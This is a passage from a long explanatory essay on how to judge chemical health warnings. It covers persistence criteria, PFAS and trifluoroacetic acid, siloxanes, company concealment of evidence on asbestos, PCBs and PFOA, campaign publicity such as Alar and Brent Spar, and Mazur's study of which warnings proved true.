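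| Bioconcentration factor | Over 5,000, or log Kow over 5 if there are no data | Over 2,000 | Over 5,000 |
| Evidence of toxicity | Required | Required | Not required |

A chemical needs a long half-life in only one medium to count as persistent, so one that breaks down within days in water can still qualify if it lasts in sediment. The Convention also requires evidence that the chemical travels far and could do harm. If the chemical travels by air, its half-life there should be more than two days. The Convention sets no numerical threshold for harm, and FAO's *Pesticide Registration Toolkit* calls that requirement "to some extent subjective".

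PFAS such as PFOS and PFOA easily meet the test for persistence but not the one for bioconcentration. They dissolve in water and bind to proteins in blood and liver rather than to fat, so their behaviour in octanol is a poor guide to how they build up in the body. Fish can also lose them through their gills, a route that air-breathing animals lack. Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, criticised REACH's original test because it missed substances that build up in mammals but not in fish. The EU has since let assessors use other evidence.

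The environmental chemist McLachlan (2018), in *Can the Stockholm convention address the spectrum of chemicals*, describes how the Convention's experts acknowledged that PFOS did not reach a factor of 5,000 in fish and relied instead on its biomagnification in air-breathing predators. They made a similar argument for PFOA, on weaker evidence. McLachlan objects that bioaccumulation is the wrong thing to look for when people get a chemical mainly from drinking water. In 2023 the EU added hazard classes for persistent substances that move easily through soil into water, an approach the German agency had promoted.

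### How a small daily intake builds up

Suppose a person takes in the same amount of a chemical every day, and the body removes a fixed share of whatever it holds. At first the body holds little and removes little, so the amount grows. It stops growing when the daily loss equals the daily intake:

amount in the body = daily intake × half-life ÷ ln 2

The average time that a molecule stays in the body is its half-life divided by the natural logarithm of 2, which is about 0.693. The table compares two chemicals, with half-lives of 2.7 years and six hours, at an intake of 1 microgram a day. Ying Li and colleagues measured the longer half-life for PFOA in Swedes whose contaminated water supply had been shut off. The shorter one is close to the half-life of caffeine.

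| | Half-life of 2.7 years | Half-life of 6 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Amount in the body once it stops growing | About 1,400 micrograms | About 0.4 micrograms |
| Time to reach 90% of that amount | 9 years | 20 hours |
| Time to lose 99% of it after intake stops | 18 years | 40 hours |

The average PFOS level in Americans' blood halved about every six years between 1999 and 2018. In people whose exposure has largely ended, it halves in three to five years. The slower national decline suggests that Americans were still taking in some PFOS after 3M stopped making it.

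The formula gives only the amount of a chemical in the body. Whether that amount is harmful depends on how toxic the chemical is. For example, a cup of coffee contains about 95 milligrams of caffeine, so the average amount of caffeine in the body of someone who drinks one cup a day is more than 20 times the amount of PFOA in the table.

The same arithmetic applies to the environment. In *Why is high persistence alone a major cause of concern?* (2019), Cousins, Ng and colleagues modelled chemicals released into the air at a constant rate. Chemicals with a half-life of 2 days stopped accumulating after 20 days. Chemicals with a half-life of 2,000 days kept accumulating for 33 to 48 years, and by then the environment contained more than 500 times as much of them as of the short-lived chemicals. In another run, emissions rose for ten years and then declined. The amount of the short-lived chemical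 fell with emissions, but the amount of the long-lived one kept rising for more than four years after emissions peaked.

### Have persistent chemicals done more harm?

Several of the best-supported warnings concerned chemicals that last. PCBs reached seals and mink through fish, and DDT thinned the eggshells of birds at the top of the food chain. In both cases, animals received harmful doses far from where anyone had used the chemical, which would have been very unlikely if the chemical had broken down within days. Lead and asbestos last too, although the legal tests are meant for organic chemicals and don't apply to metals or minerals. By contrast, the body gets rid of cyclamate, saccharin, caffeine and the ingredients of Bendectin within a few days, and the main warnings about them were overblown.

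But some short-lived chemicals have been just as dangerous. Benzene breaks down in air within weeks, and the body removes most of a dose within about two days, but the Ohio workers who died of leukaemia had breathed in more of it every working day. Vinyl chloride also leaves the body quickly, and it gave factory workers a rare liver cancer. Regulators who looked only for persistence would have missed both. Persistence also doesn't show which claims about a chemical are right. DDT is persistent, and the warning about birds proved right, but the warning about human cancer is still unresolved.

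Persistent chemicals may also look worse because they are easier to study. One blood sample gives a fair idea of someone's PFOA exposure over several years, but for a chemical with a six-hour half-life, it mostly reflects exposure over the past day. Researchers are therefore more likely to miss the harm done by short-lived chemicals.

The Convention's list grew from 12 entries to 37 by 2025, and UK Government's *Amendments to the Annexes of the Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2024) shows that governments amended it at every conference from the fourth to the tenth. This growth doesn't establish that persistence predicts harm, because only persistent chemicals can join the list. Short-lived chemicals would be missing even if they did more harm. The list also leaves out persistent chemicals that nobody has reason to nominate. A fair test would start with a broad sample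 of persistent and short-lived chemicals and compare how many in each group proved harmful.

The list is better evidence about the chemicals on it, because the Convention's experts must also conclude that each one is likely to cause significant harm far from its source. Governments added PFOS and PFOA even though neither met the numerical threshold for bioaccumulation in fish, which suggests that evidence of harm mattered more than the threshold. But the experts have mostly examined familiar kinds of chemical. McLachlan counted 16 additions by 2017, and all but one contained chlorine or bromine, like the original 12.

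### Persistent chemicals that regulators cleared or dispute

Siloxane D5 is a silicone liquid used in deodorants, shampoos and cosmetics. A 2009 assessment judged it a risk to the environment, according to the Government of Canada's *Siloxane D5 (cyclopentasiloxane, decamethyl-)*. A silicone industry council objected, and the case went to a review board of three scientists, including John Giesy, who had helped find PFOS in wildlife around the world. The board concluded in 2011 that D5 exceeded the Canadian threshold for persistence and that organisms could absorb it, but that it did not become more concentrated up the food chain and posed no danger to the environment. The Government of Canada (2012) accepted this and reversed its finding.

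The EU, by contrast, classes D5 as very persistent and very bioaccumulative, and since 2020 it has restricted the use of D5 in cosmetics that people wash off. Both conclusions could be correct, because the Canadian board asked whether D5 was dangerous, while the EU's classification requires no evidence of toxicity.

McLachlan's analysis of a close relative, D4, shows that a chemical can meet the thresholds without behaving like a typical persistent pollutant. D4 has a half-life of 242 to 365 days in sediment and a bioconcentration factor of 12,400, and it travels to the Arctic by air. But it evaporates so readily, and breaks down so quickly in air and water, that little of it reaches Arctic sediment. In a model he cites, global emissions of a million kilograms a year for 30 years left about 200,000 kilograms of one PCB in the Arctic, compared with about half a kilogram of D4. When emissions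 stopped in the model, the amount of D4 worldwide fell by a factor of about 300 within six months.

McLachlan has received research money from the silicone industry, but he testified for the Canadian government when the industry challenged the government's finding on D5. His argument is convincing for remote regions but matters less for rivers and lakes that directly receive waste water containing siloxanes.

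Fluoropolymers such as Teflon are harder to classify. They last at least as long as PFOA, but their known dangers come from other chemicals. Factories used PFOA to make Teflon, and fluoropolymers can release smaller PFAS when heated enough to break down. The persistence of the finished material is a poor predictor of either danger.

### Trifluoroacetic acid

Trifluoroacetic acid (TFA) is the smallest of the common PFAS and by far the most abundant in the environment. It forms when certain refrigerants, pesticides and drugs break down, and it hardly breaks down further. Some of those refrigerants replaced the CFCs that damaged the ozone layer.

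*The Global Threat from the Irreversible Accumulation of Trifluoroacetic Acid (TFA)* (Arp, Gredelj and colleagues, 2024) compiled 43 monitoring studies. Average and maximum TFA levels in rain, rivers, drinking water, soil and plants were more than ten times as high after 2010 as before. Part of this may be because researchers sampled different places, but repeated measurements also show an increase. Rain and snow deposited 22 to 30 tonnes of TFA a year on Germany in 1995–1996, and 68 to 98 tonnes in 2019. Removing TFA from water generally takes reverse osmosis, which forces the water through a fine membrane and typically wastes half of it.

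TFA persists in the environment but apparently not in people. *Trifluoroacetic acid*, a page from Austria's food safety agency AGES, states that people excrete it quickly, although *The Effects of Trifluoroacetic Acid (TFA) in Humans*, a 2025 review, notes that nobody has studied this in detail. TFA also doesn't count as bioaccumulative in the legal tests. Yet median levels in blood were 6 micrograms per litre in an American study and 8.5 in a Chinese one, similar to those of PFAS that stay in the body for years. TFA reaches these levels because people keep taking it in, partly from crops, which absorb it readily. Blood levels should fall quickly if intake stopped, but nobody can stop taking TFA in while it remains in water and soil.

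For years most experts considered TFA nearly harmless. In 2023 *Changes in tropospheric air quality related to the protection of stratospheric ozone*, a scientific assessment for the ozone treaty, still called it "of low toxicity in mammals". But in January 2021 companies selling chemicals that form TFA had already notified European regulators of a new study in which it harmed the development of unborn rabbits. In June 2026 the European Chemicals Agency's risk committee recommended classifying TFA as presumed toxic to human reproduction. The decision was unanimous, according to *RAC-77*, a notice from Italy's environment institute, ISPRA. The European Commission has not yet acted on the recommendation.

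A month later the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) cut the acceptable daily intake of TFA from 0.05 to 0.014 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Cavelier, Coja and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Report on consumer health‐based guidance values for trifluoroacetic acid*, started from 8.6 milligrams, a dose linked to lower thyroid hormone levels in rats, and divided it by 500. That divisor includes an extra factor of 5 because nobody had done a long-term cancer study or tested how TFA affects the developing immune system. EFSA had reached its old limit by dividing by 200, which implies a starting dose of about 10 milligrams. Since the starting dose hardly changed, most of the cut reflects greater caution about missing studies.

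Even under the new limit, current intakes of TFA look safe. AGES estimates that Austrians take in 50 to 100 micrograms a day, about a tenth of the limit for a 75-kilogram adult. The dose that harmed rabbits was about 100,000 times a typical Austrian intake. TFA posed a negligible risk in aquatic ecosystems, according to *Environmental consequences of interacting effects of changes in stratospheric ozone, ultraviolet radiation*, the 2024 update from the UN panel that assesses the effects of ozone loss. However, the panel had few data on long-term exposure.

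Arp and colleagues claim that there are "more than sufficient data" to conclude that TFA poses a risk to people and the environment. Their evidence supports the claim that exposure is rising and practically irreversible, but it doesn't show that TFA is harming anyone now, and that question is unresolved as of late 2026. If intake rose as fast as deposition has in Germany, it would grow tenfold and reach the new limit in roughly half a century. That could happen sooner, because EU emissions from one refrigerant could increase sevenfold between 2020 and 2050.

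### Is persistence alone enough to justify control?

Cousins and colleagues think governments should restrict a very persistent chemical without waiting for evidence that it accumulates in organisms or is toxic. They argue that scientists can't anticipate every harmful effect, and that if emissions continue, concentrations will keep rising and make both known and unknown effects more likely. Contamination will last for decades or longer after someone discovers a harm, and it can't be cleaned out of an ocean. Their example is CFCs. The chemist James Lovelock saw "no conceivable hazard" in them in 1973, a year before Molina and Rowland warned about their effect on ozone.

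They propose that companies estimate and reduce emissions of any very persistent chemical, and that governments phase out nonessential uses. Medical and safety uses with no alternative could continue. *The high persistence of PFAS is sufficient for their management* (Cousins, DeWitt and colleagues, 2020) applies the argument to all PFAS.

The proposal depends partly on the claim that other persistent chemicals are very likely to do damage too, but the evidence for this is weak. Cousins and colleagues discuss CFCs, PCBs and PFAS, which are famous because they did harm, and don't count the persistent chemicals that have done none. Rising concentrations also don't guarantee harm. In their model, the concentration of a chemical with a 2,000-day half-life levels off after a few decades of constant emissions, possibly far below any harmful level. The argument is stronger for TFA, because there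 is no known level at which its concentration would soon stop rising.

Another difficulty is that companies often choose a chemical because it is stable, and the alternatives can be worse. CFCs replaced refrigerants such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which can poison people when they leak. One of the newest refrigerants, HFO-1234yf, breaks down in the air within weeks but turns entirely into TFA. Cousins and colleagues would count such breakdown products, which seems essential for the rule to work.

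They make a much better case that being wrong about a chemical does more harm if it persists. Suppose that two chemicals each have a 10% chance of proving harmful, and that people take in both until governments ban them. If a chemical's half-life in the body is six hours, the exposure still to come after intake stops equals about nine hours at the old level. If the half-life is 2.7 years, it equals almost four years. A mistake about the second chemical therefore does damage for much longer. This is a good reason to test persistent chemicals earlier and release less of them while the evidence is incomplete, even if they are no more likely than others to be toxic. This calculation doesn't work for TFA, because people would keep drinking it in their water after its sources were banned.

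## What do the motives of campaigners and companies reveal?

Few people can check a half-life or a rat study, so many judge a warning by the motives of the people arguing about it. Alarms raise money for campaigners and cost companies money. But a motive helps in judging a warning only if it leads to behaviour that is more common with true warnings than with false ones, or the reverse. This test should apply to both campaigners and companies.

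### Alar and planned publicity

In October 1988 the environmental group NRDC hired a public relations firm, Fenton Communications, to publicise its report on pesticides in children's food. David Fenton later described the campaign in a memo, and The Wall Street Journal's *How a PR Firm Executed the Alar Scare* (1989) printed extracts. His firm set up magazine interviews months ahead and arranged for the television programme *60 Minutes* to break the story. About 40 million people saw the broadcast on 26 February 1989. The actress Meryl Streep announced a new campaign group about a week after the report came out, so that the media would have two stories instead of one. Fenton wrote that the campaign had brought NRDC "substantial, immediate revenue" for its work on pesticides.

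Some schools then banned apples, which Fenton said NRDC had never recommended. The Los Angeles Times (1994) cited economists' estimates that the industry lost more than $100 million. Apple growers hired a larger public relations firm for $700,000 and put up $2 million for advertising. Negin's *The Alar "Scare" Was for Real* says the American Council on Science and Health, which attacked NRDC's report, had received money from Alar's manufacturer, Uniroyal.

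The memo explains why so many people heard about Alar, but it isn't evidence about whether Alar causes cancer. Concern about Alar also predated the campaign. According to NRDC's *All About Alar*, the baby food company Gerber had stopped accepting treated apples by 1986, and the EPA had moved to ban Alar before the broadcast. The publicity did give people a poor idea of how large and urgent the risk was. Negin, who defends the warning, accepts that viewers mistook a danger from years of exposure for an immediate one.

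He is less convincing when he writes that the courts "repeatedly vindicated" the programme. Growers had sued for $250 million, and the appeals court held that they had not produced enough evidence that the broadcast was false. That is a good reason to dismiss a lawsuit, but it doesn't show that the broadcast was right.

Broadcasters have publicised true warnings in much the same way. In July 1982 British television showed *Alice – A Fight for Life*, a documentary about a woman dying of mesothelioma after working in an asbestos factory for less than a year as a teenager. Millions watched it, and the government soon tightened its limits on asbestos.

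### Greenpeace and the Brent Spar

In 1995 Shell planned to sink the Brent Spar, a disused floating oil store, in the deep Atlantic. Greenpeace activists occupied it from 30 April and took samples. On 16 June the group claimed that more than 5,500 tonnes of oil remained on board (Hacke, 2023). Shell abandoned its plan four days later, after protests and a boycott of its petrol stations.

In September Peter Melchett, the head of Greenpeace UK, apologised to Shell. The Los Angeles Times' *Greenpeace Admits Error Against Shell* (1995) explains that the sampling equipment had stuck in a pipe and never reached the tank. Det Norske Veritas, a Norwegian inspection company Shell paid to audit the contents, found 74 to 103 tonnes of oil, according to The Independent's *'Glaring error' on Brent Spar toxic waste*. Greenpeace's figure was more than 50 times too high. Greenpeace had also supported a sworn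 statement that someone had hidden toxic waste on board. The inspectors found no evidence of this, and Oil & Gas Journal's *DNV inventories contaminants on Brent loading buoy* (1995) reports that the witness kept changing his story.

Shell made mistakes too. Its estimate of 53 tonnes of oil was between a quarter and a half too low. It also estimated less than 20 grams of PCBs, but the inspectors thought there could be up to 8 kilograms, or 400 times as much. This may have been a proportionally larger error than Greenpeace's, although Shell argued that even ten times its estimates of pollutants would not have posed a significant threat in water that deep.

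Melchett wrote that Greenpeace had often stressed that its results were not definitive (Oil & Gas Journal, *Greenpeace*, 1995). The claim about the oil was overblown whether or not the error was honest, though its honesty matters for Greenpeace's reputation. Greenpeace also made the claim late in the campaign, and its main objection, that sinking the Spar would set a precedent for dumping other installations, did not depend on it. In 1998 governments banned the dumping of most such structures in the north-east Atlantic. The ban shows that Greenpeace persuaded them, but it is not evidence that sinking the Spar would have done measurable harm.

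### Have campaigners amplified true warnings?

Defenders of campaigners reply that campaigners often draw attention to true warnings that officials have neglected, and NRDC's record supports this. In 1974, within months of Molina and Rowland's paper on the ozone layer, NRDC petitioned American regulators to ban CFCs from spray cans. In 1976 it won a court ruling that forced the EPA to set a limit for lead in the air. Anyone who dismissed NRDC's claims because they brought it money and members would have been wrong about lead and ozone, though probably right about its estimate for Alar.

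In these cases, campaigners did well when they publicised other people's research and badly when they produced their own numbers. NRDC based its warnings about ozone and lead on published research, but it calculated the number of Alar cancers itself, and Greenpeace took its own samples. These cases are too few to establish a rule, but they are a reason to check where a campaign's main figure comes from.

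### Lawyers, scientists and journals

Lawyers and their expert witnesses can profit directly from an alarm. Lawyers preparing a case against the makers of the MMR vaccine paid Andrew Wakefield more than £400,000, which he did not disclose in the 1998 paper that started the alarm over the vaccine and autism. That warning was false, but lawyers have also brought bad cases over real hazards. In 2005 a federal judge in Texas examined about 10,000 claims for silicosis, a lung disease that silica dust causes, and concluded that lawyers and doctors had manufactured diagnoses for money.

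Schachtman Law's *Selikoff Timeline & Asbestos Litigation History (Revised)*, a blog post critical of people who sue over asbestos, says that a "litigation industry" depends on Irving Selikoff's legacy and that his followers testify as expert witnesses. *The Case for a Global Ban on Asbestos* instead criticizes companies, saying they keep paying for research on white asbestos because nobody else has a reason to reopen a settled question. Both criticisms can be true. Lawsuits also paid for the best study of PFOA and uncovered most of the company documents described below, so lawyers' involvement is a poor guide to whether a warning is right.

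Scientists have a milder incentive, because journals prefer positive findings. In 1998 A. L. Misakian and Lisa Bero reported that studies of passive smoking took a median of three years to be published if their results were statistically significant, and five years if they were not. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Kabat writes in Quillette (2023) that his team found no clear association between passive smoking and lung cancer, but drew no conclusion because it had too few cases. He says others then treated often poor studies as further evidence of harm. The tobacco industry helped pay for a later study in which Kabat again found no clear link.

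The warning about passive smoking was right despite this bias, and IARC classified second-hand smoke as carcinogenic to humans (Group 1) in 2002. When negative studies are published late or never, the early evidence exaggerates real hazards and can make harmless things look dangerous. The first estimates of a harm will therefore probably shrink, but we can't know from this which harms will turn out not to exist.

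### How much does funding change the findings?

In *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) studied 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. They recorded what each review concluded, how good it was, and whether its authors had ties to the tobacco industry.

| Authors | Reviews | Concluded that passive smoking is harmless |
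|---|---|---|
| Tied to the tobacco industry | 31 | 29 (94%) |
| No known ties | 75 | 10 (13%) |

The quality of a review did not predict its conclusion once ties to the tobacco industry were taken into account. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that authors with such ties were "88 times more likely" to find no harm, but 88 is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. The odds were 29 to 2 for authors with ties and 10 to 65 for the others, which gives a ratio of about 94, or 88 after adjustment. Authors with ties were about seven times as likely to find no harm (94% compared with 13%).

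Passive smoking does cause lung cancer, so these figures show how often each group gave false reassurance. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of tied authors and 80% of the others would have called it harmless if it had been. A reassuring review by a tied author would then be almost equally likely whether passive smoking was harmless (95%) or harmful (94%), so readers could learn almost nothing from it. A reassuring review by one of the other authors would be useful evidence, because it would be about six times as likely if passive smoking was harmless (80%) as if it was harmful (13%).

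Funding usually makes less difference than this. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined studies of drug and medical device research, and found that company-funded work reached favourable conclusions about 1.3 times as often as other work. But the gap can be wide where experts still disagree. In 2005 Frederick vom Saal and Claude Hughes counted 115 animal studies of low doses of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. Of the 104 government-funded studies, 94 reported an effect, but none of the 11 industry-funded ones did. Vom Saal and Hughes pointed out that some industry studies had used a strain of rat that responds weakly to oestrogen, which bisphenol A imitates. Industry scientists replied that their studies were larger and followed stricter protocols. The gap shows that one group or both had a bias, but finding out which requires examining the studies' methods.

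### What the company files contained

In 1935 the editor of *Asbestos*, a trade magazine, wrote to ask Sumner Simpson, president of the manufacturer Raybestos, whether she could publish an article on asbestosis. She noted that he had always asked the magazine to print nothing about the disease and that it had complied. Simpson then told Vandiver Brown, a lawyer at the larger company Johns-Manville, that the less anyone said about asbestos, the better off they would be, and Brown agreed. A 1978 press report reproduced by Common Dreams (2024) quotes the letters.

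British inspectors had already published strong evidence on asbestosis, so Simpson and Brown were trying to limit publicity about a known disease. On cancer, the companies had evidence that nobody else had. From 1936 a group of them paid the Saranac Laboratory in New York State to test asbestos dust on animals, on condition that they owned the results. In 1943 its director, Leroy Gardner, told them that more than 80% of one group of mice had developed tumours. He suspected that this strain of mice was prone to tumours and wanted to repeat the experiment, but he died in 1946. The companies then had the laboratory leave cancer out of the report it published in 1951. *The silence* (Lilienfeld, 1991) concludes that the industry and many of its insurers "systematically developed and then suppressed" evidence that asbestos causes cancer. Gardner's result was weak, but other scientists could have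 followed it up years before Richard Doll's 1955 study.

The American Petroleum Institute's 1948 review of benzene is weaker evidence of concealment. It said that only zero exposure was absolutely safe, because the body builds up no tolerance and people differ in susceptibility, but it also recommended a limit of 50 ppm. A company could have accepted both points and still sincerely argued in 1977 that 10 ppm was safe enough.

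In 1969, three years after Sören Jensen found PCBs in Swedish wildlife, their main American producer, Monsanto, set up a committee whose aims included protecting sales and profits. In a plan that October, staff accepted that PCBs had spread widely, and compared the likely costs and profits of doing nothing, stopping production, and admitting the problem while withdrawing from some uses. Monsanto stopped selling PCBs for the most polluting uses over the next few years, but supplied electrical companies until 1977. This planning is compatible with prudent management, but a letter from 1975 is more damaging. A contract laboratory had described PCBs as "slightly tumorigenic" in rats, and Monsanto asked it to write "does not appear to be carcinogenic" instead, which it did.

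*The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) analysed 39 documents on PFAS from 1961 to 2006, mostly from DuPont and 3M. Robert Bilott, the lawyer who sued DuPont over PFOA (C8), had obtained them through his lawsuits and donated them to an archive at the University of California, San Francisco. The team checked every document for six strategies known from tobacco and other industries, such as suppressing unfavourable research. To find out what the public could have known, they also searched a database of medical papers. Only 66 of the 595 papers it returned for 1940 to 2002 were published before 1980.

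The archive contains several contrasts between private findings and what the companies told others:

| Private finding | Statement to staff or the public |
|---|---|
| 1979: two dogs died within two days of a single dose of a PFOA salt | 1980: C8 has a low toxicity, "like table salt" |
| 1981: of eight babies born to exposed workers, two had defects of the eyes or face | 1981: "We know of no evidence of birth defects caused by C-8" |
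| 1990: C8 linked to testicular tumours in rats | 1991 draft press release: C8 has no known ill effects in people at the levels detected |

Gaber and colleagues found that suppression was the companies' main strategy. In Undark (2023), the team adds that some documents carried instructions to return them "for destruction". DuPont moved women out of jobs that exposed them to C8 but did not tell staff about the two babies.

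The team also claims that the companies knew by 1970 that C8 was "highly toxic when inhaled", forty years before the public health community did. The claim is partly misleading. The 1970 phrase describes poisoning by a large dose, not cancer from years of drinking contaminated water. From the 1980s, university and company scientists published animal studies showing liver damage, about two decades after DuPont first saw enlarged livers in rats. DuPont scientists published a paper on the testicular tumours in 1992. The companies had a long head start, but for most effects it was closer to twenty years than forty. The sample is also small, as the team acknowledges, and it came from a lawyer suing DuPont, so it can't show how often the companies' tests found nothing.

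The most disturbing document concerns birth defects, which later research has not linked to PFOA. If about 3% of babies have a major defect, the chance that two or more of eight would have one is only about 2%. DuPont therefore had good reason to investigate and no excuse for telling staff that it knew of no evidence of a link. But the C8 Science Panel, which studied far more births, found no probable link between PFOA and birth defects, though it could have missed a small increase in one rare defect.

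### Public denial and private knowledge

Companies also fought warnings that turned out to be wrong. Makers and users of sweeteners paid for newspaper advertisements against the saccharin ban, and Abbott asked the FDA more than once to allow cyclamate again. Merrell Dow defended the pregnancy drug Bendectin in court for years and was right about the drug, although people had good reason to distrust the company. In 1964 its parent company had pleaded no contest to charges over false animal data for MER/29, a cholesterol drug that caused cataracts.

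| Claim | Verdict | Did companies dispute it publicly? | Did they have private evidence for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos causes cancer | Vindicated | Yes | Yes, from mice in 1943 |
| PCBs can cause cancer | Vindicated | Yes | Yes, from rats in 1975 |
| PFOA can cause cancer | Vindicated | Yes | Yes, but DuPont scientists soon published some of it |
| Benzene is dangerous at low doses | Vindicated | Yes | Partly, in the 1948 review |
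| Saccharin causes cancer in people | Overblown | Yes | None known |
| Cyclamate causes cancer in people | Overblown | Yes | Yes, from rats in 1969, but Abbott reported it |
| Bendectin causes birth defects | Overblown | Yes | None that held up |
| About 250 in a million preschoolers will get cancer from Alar | Probably overblown | Yes | None known for a risk that large |

Companies publicly disputed all eight claims, so denial has a likelihood ratio of 1 here and doesn't help distinguish correct warnings from overblown ones. Denial can also be sincere. Robert Kehoe was confident enough in his case for leaded petrol to recommend publishing Clair Patterson's attack on it.

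Private evidence that a company withheld while denying the harm is more informative. Such evidence has been found for asbestos and PCBs, and to some extent for PFOA, but for none of the four overblown claims. However, eight famous cases are too few for a reliable ratio, and lawyers mostly search a company's files after people have fallen ill. Nobody has searched the files of companies whose products proved harmless as thoroughly as Bilott searched DuPont's.

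Unfavourable results in company files are also common. In 1991 the EPA offered reduced fines to companies that handed over health studies they should already have reported, and they sent in more than 10,000. Few of these can have been early signs of a disaster like asbestos. An unfavourable animal result in a company's files therefore proves little unless the test was sound and used relevant doses.

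Private evidence must also bear on the public claim it is used to support. In 1992 Dow Corning released internal papers about its silicone breast implants, including a 1975 memo that told salesmen to wipe oily samples clean before showing them to surgeons. The papers were good evidence only that the implants leaked, but many people took them as proof that implants caused autoimmune disease.

Such documents usually surface too late to help anyone judge the warning. The 1935 asbestos letters became public in 1978, according to Multinational Monitor (1987), well after Doll and Selikoff had established the cancer risk. Monsanto's papers became widely known in 2002, more than twenty years after the American ban on PCBs. The PFAS documents were an exception, because Bilott sent many of them to the EPA in 2001, eleven years before the C8 Science Panel finished its work. The agency later penalised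 DuPont for failing to report what it knew.

Well-informed people's decisions about their own money are sometimes visible much earlier. American and Canadian insurers began refusing to cover asbestos workers soon after 1918, according to *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States*, because they expected the workers' diseases to be expensive. Their refusal came decades before the companies' letters were released, and it was better evidence than any public statement because it meant giving up premiums. But the value of such evidence depends on what the insurer is covering. A life insurer loses money when workers die young, whereas Merrell Dow's insurance became expensive because people were suing over Bendectin, not because the drug caused birth defects.

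## Which features of a warning predicted its fate?

Company files and insurers' decisions rarely become public while people are still deciding whether to believe a warning. In *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), Allan Mazur, an engineer and sociologist at Syracuse University, compared 31 old health warnings to find clues that a newspaper reader could have noticed from the start. He found that the best clue was who had issued the warning.

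### Mazur's 31 warnings

Mazur took his cases from *Technology and Social Shock* (1977), Edward Lawless's casebook of public controversies over technology. Grantome's summary of the research grant describes a collection of more than 40 warnings from 1947 to 1973. Mazur used 31 from 1948 to 1971, including ones about fluoridated water, DDT, cyclamate, nuclear weapons tests and the contraceptive pill. He wanted old cases because scientists usually come to agree about a hazard given enough time, and they had studied most of these for more than 30 years.

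He first judged each warning against later research, and counted 18 as true and 13 as false. He then recorded what people could have known at the outset, including who first brought the warning to the press, what biases its main promoters had, and how the media covered it. Finally, he checked which of these features distinguished the true warnings from the false.

Warnings from scientists doing ordinary research at a recognised institution were true more than twice as often as warnings from government officials or citizen campaigners. Warnings were also more likely to be true if they appeared when the news wasn't already full of other health scares. Hype made no difference to how likely a warning was to be true. *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review in *Resources*, the magazine of the book's publisher, quotes Mazur's definition of hyped warnings as those for which "sources or journalists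 made unusual efforts to increase news coverage".

The findings on source and isolation may partly reflect the same effect. Researchers publish when they finish their work, whatever is in the news, whereas officials and campaigners often respond to the latest scare. Warnings from research institutions would then be isolated more often, and isolation would appear to predict a warning's fate even if only the source mattered. Separating the two would take far more than 31 cases.

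Whether a warning was isolated is also a crude guide to whether that particular warning was right. In October 1969 the American government banned cyclamate, and baby food makers stopped adding MSG. In November the government said it would phase out all but essential uses of DDT. Someone who distrusted every warning that autumn would have been right about cyclamate but wrong about DDT's harm to birds.

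### From "twice as often" to a likelihood ratio

Mazur compared the share of scientists' warnings that were true with the share of other people's warnings that were true. If the first share was twice the second, the likelihood ratio is not necessarily 2, because that ratio compares the share of true warnings that came from scientists with the share of false warnings that did. It therefore depends on how many of the 31 warnings came from each kind of source.

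The numbers in this table are invented, but every row fits Mazur's totals and his finding of "more than twice as often". The last column applies each ratio to a new warning from a scientist, assuming that only one new warning in five is right.

| True warnings from research institutions | True warnings from officials and campaigners | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the new warning is right |
|---|---|---|---|
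| 9 of 10 | 9 of 21 | 6.5 | 62% |
| 12 of 14 | 6 of 17 | 4.3 | 52% |
| 15 of 22 | 3 of 9 | 1.5 | 28% |

In the middle row, 12 of the 18 true warnings (67%) and 2 of the 13 false ones (15%) came from research institutions, a ratio of 4.3. If the starting odds that a new warning is right are 1 to 4, they rise to 4.3 to 4, or a 52% chance, when it comes from a research institution. A new warning from an official or campaigner would have a 9% chance of being right.

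The raw percentages are misleading because more than half of all the warnings in Mazur's collection were true. In the middle row, 86% of the scientists' warnings were true. If true warnings are rarer among new ones, a scientific source still makes a warning more likely to be true, but the chance is much lower than 86%.

### How reliable is the finding?

The sample has only 31 cases. If the source made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least as wide as the one in the middle row about 0.6% of the time, and one at least as wide as in the last row about 8% of the time. Mazur also examined several features, which made it more likely that at least one would look useful by chance. With so few cases, he could also have missed a real difference between hyped and ordinary warnings unless it was large.

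Some of Mazur's verdicts are also open to dispute. Hansen and Tickner attribute seven of their 88 alleged false alarms to him, and they consider two of the seven, MSG and mercury in fish, to be real risks. They classified none of the seven as a regulatory false positive, but most of their labels are compatible with a false warning. For example, they call the alarms over laundry detergents and the spray Mace "unregulated", which only means that no authority acted.

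Later trials of MSG mostly support the sceptics, but the evidence on mercury is more worrying. In 1997 Philippe Grandjean and colleagues reported that Faroese children with more mercury exposure before birth did slightly worse on tests of language, attention and memory. Their mothers got most of the mercury from whale meat, and a study in the Seychelles, where people eat a lot of ocean fish, found no clear harm. American officials still advise pregnant women to avoid swordfish and a few other species. The warning about mercury is therefore at least partly right. The collection is so small that a few such changes would matter. If two of the warnings from officials and campaigners counted as false alarms in the middle row proved true, the likelihood ratio would fall from 4.3 to 3.3, and scientists' warnings would no longer be true twice as often as the others.

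Hindsight may also have affected how Mazur described the warnings. Someone who knows that a warning proved right may be more likely to call its source reputable. This is less of a problem for plain facts, such as who employed the scientist, than for judgments about bias or hype.

By both of Mazur's rules, Rachel Carson's warning in *Silent Spring* should have been doubtful, yet she was right about birds. Carson was a trained biologist, but in 1962 she did not work for a research institution, and Mazur counts her as a citizen. Resources adds that her warning was not isolated, because readers remembered the alarms over cranberries and thalidomide. Thalidomide became a major story in American newspapers before the book came out in September 1962, but a month after *The New Yorker* began printing her text in June.

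Whether Carson is an exception depends on which of her claims we score. Mazur was studying health risks, and a single verdict of true or false can't show both that she was right about birds and that the claim about human cancer is unresolved. Coding her as a citizen also doesn't show where her evidence came from. She listed more than 50 pages of sources, many of them scientific papers. Her book fits the pattern among campaigners, who did better when they used other people's research than when they produced their own numbers.

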